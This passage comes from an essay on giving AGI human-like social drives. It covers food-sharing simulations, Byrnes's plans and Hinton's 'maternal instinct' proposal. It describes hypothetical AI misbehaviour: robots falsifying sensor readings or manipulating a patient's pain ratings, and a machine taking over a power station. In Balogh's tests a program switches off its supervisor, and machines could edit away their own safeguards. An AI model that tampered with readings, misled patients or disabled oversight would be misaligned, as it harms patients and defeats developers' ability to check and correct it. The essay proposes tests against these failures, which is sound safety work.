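| Sees the partner's expression, no coupling | 356 ± 29 | 368 ± 31 |
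| Coupling only | 2,147 ± 558 | 1,628 ± 795 |
| Both | 2,625 ± 499 | 1,125 ± 802 |

Agents in this world lose 0.003 units of energy at each step, and a run ends when either agent's energy falls one unit below its set point. A partner that started at its set point and got no food would last 333 steps, so the possessors without coupling had apparently contributed almost nothing.

Partners survived longer when the possessor had coupling but had never learned to read expressions. Yoshida and Man didn't expect this and have no firm explanation for it. An arbitrary reading still changes as the partner gets hungrier, so a possessor that tries to keep the reading steady may sometimes end up feeding the partner. If so, an agent in a simple world can look caring without understanding what its partner needs.

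A larger limit of the experiments is that they do not show how an agent could acquire the coupling. In the first version of *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality* (2024), Yoshida and Man call the coupling "hypothetical" and add it to the reward function by hand, so their results show only what it does once an agent has it. The results fit Byrnes's view that programmers have to supply a social drive better than they fit the hope that vulnerability will produce one.

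The other limit is that both agents used the same network to turn energy into expressions, which a machine and a human don't share. Suppose a delivery robot moves slowly when its battery is low. If it judged people by its own expressions, it might think a healthy but slow-moving old man was starving and overlook a woman pacing the room with a kidney stone. Giving the partner a different expression network would show how much the agents still cooperate when their expressions don't match.

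### What a social drive needs

In section 5 of *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes divides the problem of installing such a drive in an AGI into three parts. The AGI needs concepts of human feelings that the rest of its code can identify. It has to use those concepts when it notices or thinks about a person. The concepts then have to trigger reward or punishment.

Byrnes considers three ways to get the concepts. Developers could copy biology by giving the AGI human-like emotions of its own. They could let it watch people until it forms the concepts, then find the concepts inside it and label them. Or they could write the concepts by hand, though he suspects this makes little sense, because most of the work lies in connecting a concept to sights, sounds and situations, and the AGI has to learn those connections. He leans towards finding and labelling the concepts.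 All three would be easier with a detailed account of how human emotions work, which nobody has.

For the other two parts, Byrnes can think of no alternative to roughly following the brain. Videos of people could give the AGI occasions for sympathy, but it would need people to react to it in order to learn to want their approval. He imagines ordinary conversations in which someone brings the AGI a problem, it solves the problem, and the person says "great!"

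### A simulated body during training

A simulated body would come closest to reproducing how people learn. The AGI would train in a virtual body that got hungry and hurt, with a face and voice that reacted as a person's would. This could reduce the mismatch between the machine's expressions and ours, but only if the simulation were accurate. Developers might simulate hunger and injury well but get grief or embarrassment wrong, because they don't know in enough detail what produces those feelings or how people show them.

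The developers could test for this before connecting the concepts to any reward. The machine would watch videos of patients and estimate their pain, and the developers would compare its estimates with the patients' own ratings. The patients should include people whose faces show little expression, such as some people with Parkinson's disease, so that a machine that recognizes pain only in people who look like its virtual self would fail the test.

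A simulated body also creates a risk of suffering. *Why and How Not to Build a Conscious Robot* (The Good Determinist, 2026) argues that keeping a machine unconscious harms nobody, whereas a conscious machine might suffer terribly without anyone being able to tell. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger has proposed a moratorium on designs that might lead to artificial experience. Since developers haven't stopped, The Good Determinist suggests leaving out the functions that seem to go with consciousness in animals. One candidate for omission, from a list by the philosopher David Chalmers, is a model of oneself in the world that can represent situations as good or bad for oneself. A virtual body with pain signals would push a machine towards developing such a model.

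Experts disagree about whether such a machine could suffer. Seth thinks consciousness is probably limited to living things, in which case a virtual burn would cause no suffering. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, sees no reason why AIs can't have subjective experiences, according to TU Wien Informatics' *Vienna Gödel Lecture 2026 with Geoffrey Hinton* (2026). If he is right, a training programme that restarted a painful virtual childhood thousands of times could do enormous harm.

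Weaker pain might be enough. In the earlier model of the compassion circuit, the link from pain to displeasure settles at the strength of the displeasure that an injury causes, which was 0.8 for Ana. Developers could reduce the machine's displeasure to 0.08 and raise its arousal from 2 to 20. When Tom burned his hand, its reward would be

−(1 × 20 × 0.08 × 5) = −8

which is the same as Ana's. By training copies with weaker and weaker pain signals, developers could find the weakest that still produced a normal reaction to other people's injuries.

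But the machine would still get a punishment of −8 whenever it saw someone burned. If punishment makes a machine suffer, compassion would make it suffer, and a machine that looked after thousands of patients would see a lot of pain. Rewarding it for relieving pain without punishing it for seeing pain would avoid this, but would give it a reason to let people get hurt so that it could rescue them. The homeostatic formula removes that incentive, because the machine loses at least as much reward when a person's deficit grows as it gains when the deficit shrinks again.

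No known test can establish whether a machine suffers. Its calm answers would be poor evidence that it does not, as they were for language models that researchers had steered towards pain.

### Needs of the machine's own

A machine also has real needs, such as energy and computing time. Man and Damasio's proposal to build machines that look after themselves would use these needs, and developers wouldn't have to simulate a human body. People could also help the machine by meeting its needs. If a hospital robot had a circuit like Byrnes's, and the circuit came to treat people who met the robot's needs as friends, a nurse who regularly plugged the robot in might become one.

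Running short of computing time isn't much like being thirsty or bereaved. If the robot learned what distress looks like from its own shortages, it might react more strongly to an overloaded server than to a crying child. To test this, developers could let it choose between helping a thirsty person and helping another robot of the same model with a low battery. If it usually chose the other robot, its sympathy would be mainly for things like itself.

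A machine with a need of its own can also put that need before people's needs. In the food-sharing world, making the possessor's own hunger count m times as much raises the threshold for sharing from 0.1 to 0.1 × m. With k at 0.5, the possessor stops feeding its hungry partner once m exceeds 5, or if the risk of going hungry rises above 50 per cent.

Futurism's *Mommy Issues*, citing CNN, reports that Hinton predicted intelligent agents would quickly develop two subgoals anyway, to stay alive and to get more control. A built-in need for energy would make survival a goal in itself. This need might be less dangerous than a drive to increase a bank balance, because energy beyond the set point brings no further reward. But a machine that cared about its future energy would still have a reason to take over the power station.

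Developers could look for this by gradually increasing how much the machine must give up to help and recording when it stops helping. A robot might give up a tenth of its charge for a patient but not half. They would need to repeat the test as the machine became more capable, and in situations where it had no evidence that anyone was watching.

Tampering is another danger, because the reward depends on a reading of the machine's energy and not on the energy itself. People do something similar when they drink coffee to feel less tired without resting. A robot that falsified its battery reading would eventually stop working, which limits the damage. But if its reward also depended on a reading of a patient's condition, it could falsify that reading and keep working while the patient got worse. Developers could detect such tampering in a closed test environment by leaving both readings open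 to it and checking them against hidden sensors.

### Reward from human reports and measurements

Developers could leave out the machine's needs altogether and reward it for reducing a person's distress:

reward = β(distress now − distress next)

The machine's designers could measure people's distress by asking them how they felt, monitoring their heart rates or having doctors examine them. The machine would learn from people what pain looks like, so its own expressions wouldn't have to match theirs. It also wouldn't need pain of its own, though it would still be punished when someone's distress rose.

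The weakness of this approach is that distress can seem to fall when it hasn't. Suppose a patient rates her pain at 7 out of 10. A nursing robot that finds and treats the cause might bring the rating down to 4 and earn 3β. If the robot instead tells her that patients who complain have to stay longer, she might say 1, and the robot would earn 6β. A heart monitor's reading is harder to change by talking to her, but a sedative can lower it without treating the cause of her pain. A drive for approval has the same weakness, since flattery or brainwashing could satisfy it.

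The developers could have a doctor examine some of the patients later who had reported feeling comfortable, and never use the results as reward. If the ratings kept improving but the examination results didn't, the robot would probably be influencing the ratings. The test would stop working if the robot learned to influence the doctor too. The doctor should also examine patients who give no ratings, such as newborn babies and people with advanced dementia, because the robot might ignore them.

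Byrnes's preferred alternative starts with a drive that has little to do with bodies or approval. In his example, someone might come to take pride in knowing about wine because his friends admire wine experts, or because he loves wine, which leads him to admire other enthusiasts and then to be proud of being one himself. By the second route, an AGI that disliked confusion and enjoyed understanding things might become proud of being honest and clear with people. Byrnes thinks this is more promising than rewarding the AGI for a particular person's approval, which would probably teach it to seem honest before it learned to be honest.

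He imagines an argumentative, truth-seeking AGI that would tell people its conclusions about the dangers of AI and what they could do about them. He calls this his favourite plan but expects it to fail, and he isn't sure whether it would require human-like emotions. Developers could test such an AGI by asking it questions whose true answers would disappoint the person asking. An honest AGI would have less reason to falsify a patient's pain rating, but honesty wouldn't make it compassionate, since it could describe her prognosis accurately without being troubled by it.

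### Whom the machine would care about

Any drive to reduce other people's distress also needs a way to decide what counts as a person. Byrnes calls this the problem of getting the right "moral circle". If the circle is too small, an AGI might care as little about some people as most of us care about bacteria. If it is too large, the AGI might spend resources on the happiness of teddy bears that it could have spent on people.

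Programmers could already imitate some of the brain's innate detectors of other people with ordinary software, and Byrnes would also reward the AGI for paying attention to people. But the detectors would respond too weakly to some people and too strongly to some objects. A patient on a ventilator, with a mask over her face, doesn't walk or talk, while a toy robot may do both. Developers could measure the machine's sympathy reward for people who look, sound or move in unusual ways, and for dolls, statues and cartoon characters in the same apparent distress. A weak response to the patient would show that the machine's sympathy was too narrow, and a strong response to the toy would show that it was too broad.

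Better detectors wouldn't be enough, because people also change their minds about who deserves concern. Someone who thinks of bees as little machines may read an essay, or notice that their friends care about bees, and start caring too. Byrnes speculates that before a cultural change around 1300–800 BC, adults in the Near East generally experienced realistic images as alive, which would help explain why they fed and dressed statues.

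An AGI can also come to care about fewer others because caring is unpleasant. Just as Ana might persuade herself that Tom isn't really her friend, an AGI that found a ward full of patients distressing might gradually come to see them as cases to process. Developers would therefore have to repeat the measurements after the AGI had worked with suffering people for months, and after it had read arguments for caring about more or fewer kinds of creature.

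Byrnes leans towards an AGI that cares specifically about people and treats animals well to the extent that people want it to. He thinks most people do want this when it costs nothing. That wouldn't help farm animals much, because treating them better usually costs money.

### A parental drive

Hinton proposed a more ambitious substitute in August 2025, at an industry conference in Las Vegas. According to Egan, in *The ‘godfather of AI’ reveals the only way humanity can survive*, he said that trying to keep AI submissive wouldn't work because AI would be much smarter than people and would find ways around their controls. He suggested giving AI "maternal instincts" instead, because the only example he knew of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one was a baby controlling its mother. He admitted he didn't know how to do this technically.

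Churchland describes mothers who mind a threat to their infants about as much as one to themselves. Such a mother would have a coupling weight of about 1 in the food-sharing formula. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (Balogh, 2026) quotes Hinton as saying in November 2025 that we have to make AI "care about us more than it cares about itself". That would put the weight above 1, where the possessor feeds its partner first even when both are hungry.

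In code, a parental drive might be little more than a strong sympathy reward that never turns off. Byrnes sees no need to copy the brain's separate circuits for love, because he doesn't expect building them to differ in any interesting way from building sympathy and approval. A copy of a real parent's drive might also respond too strongly to babies and overlook adults, who rarely cry when they need help and some of whom hide that they need it.

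Balogh tested some of these ideas in a small simulated world. People in it become thirsty and ask for water, and a learning program has two steps in which to bring it. The program can also work on a task of its own. In this experiment the learning program is the child, and a second program, the "mother", supervises its training and then leaves.

The program gets a reward of 3 for serving someone. The simplest way to make it care about people is to add a penalty for neglecting or harming them. It will still neglect them if the reward for its own task is greater than 3 plus the penalty, which means above 13 for a penalty of 10 and above 1,003 for a penalty of 1,000. A fixed penalty is therefore reliable only if the program's other rewards have an upper limit. Rewards based on hunger have one in Yoshida and Man's food-sharing world, but rewards based on a bank balance can keep growing.

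Balogh therefore uses a veto. A separate part of the program learns how acceptable each action is for the people it affects. The program chooses by its own reward, but only among the acceptable actions or, if there are none, the least harmful ones. The veto has to account for later effects as well as immediate ones. When the only water was poisoned, a version that judged only immediate effects let the program put off helping until every remaining option was harmful. With a veto that looked ahead, the program learned to replace the water without being shown how.

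The experiments also suggest some useful tests for more capable machines:

| Test | Result in Balogh's world |
|---|---|
| Reverse which outcomes count as harmful | A program that learned only from its own reward behaved exactly as before, so it had been indifferent to harm |
| Introduce someone new | A program that had learned people by name failed the newcomer in a quarter to a third of cases, while one that processed everyone in the same way transferred immediately |
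| Add a source that always says everything is fine | Neglect became acceptable once this source had 37.5 per cent of the weight in training, and poisoning once it had 50 per cent |
| Let the program switch off its supervisor | It had a reason to do so whenever the reward for helping was less than about 82 per cent of the reward for its own task |

The last result is worrying because the program kept obeying the veto. It got rid of its supervisor to stop supervision from interfering with its work, not to harm anyone. A real machine might do the same to developers who wanted to check whether it was kind.

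Balogh provides good evidence that a fixed amount of concern may not outweigh a growing temptation. But the veto depends on a list of harms that somebody wrote in advance for a world with very few kinds of situation. Writing such a list for human life would bring back the symbol grounding problem. The veto also works more like the refusals Carlsmith wants than like compassion, though it requires the program to bring water when it can.

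A machine that could rewrite its own code might remove either a veto or an instinct. Hinton's answer is that most mothers wouldn't turn off their maternal instinct even if it made life easier, because they know their child would suffer (Zhao, 2025). That is a good reason to expect a caring machine to reject an obvious offer to make it callous, but it might still lose its concern through a series of changes that each seemed harmless. In October 2026, Hinton himself questioned whether a protective drive would last in systems that can change their own code (EconoTimes, *2024 Nobel Laureate Geoffrey Hinton Says Future AI Must Protect People*, 2026). Developers could test this by offering a copy of the machine upgrades that would make it faster but weaken its sympathy, and hiding that side effect in some of them. If the copy rejected only the upgrades whose side effect was visible, the machine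 would need better ways to check its own changes.

Even a parental drive that lasted might leave people with little say over their lives. Hinton often says that you can fire an assistant but not your mother, a line TechCentral.ie quotes in an article criticizing his metaphor as sexist. Being unable to fire the machine would be reassuring only if it were always right. In Ma (2026), *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*, Hinton acknowledges that even a very benevolent superintelligence would often take control away from people, because that is how to get things done.

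Too much help could also make people passive. Rousse argues in *Care, Human Enfeeblement, and the Existential Implications of AGI* (2026) that people learn to care by dealing with uncertainty, making commitments and working things out with each other. A machine that settled every difficulty for them would take away that practice. Good caregivers sometimes overrule what a child wants, but only to help the child become independent. Hinton seems to want this too. According to BetaKit's *AI godfather Geoffrey Hinton says we must convince AI*, one of his slides said that a maternal AI could want people "to realize their full but rather limited potential".

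Developers could test whether the drive they had built supported people's independence or only their comfort by checking whether people who had lived with the machine for a year could do more or less for themselves. They could also have someone ask the machine to stop helping with a task it did better than that person. A drive that responded only to comfort would give the machine a reason to keep helping, like a father who still does his grown daughter's tax return after she has asked him not to.
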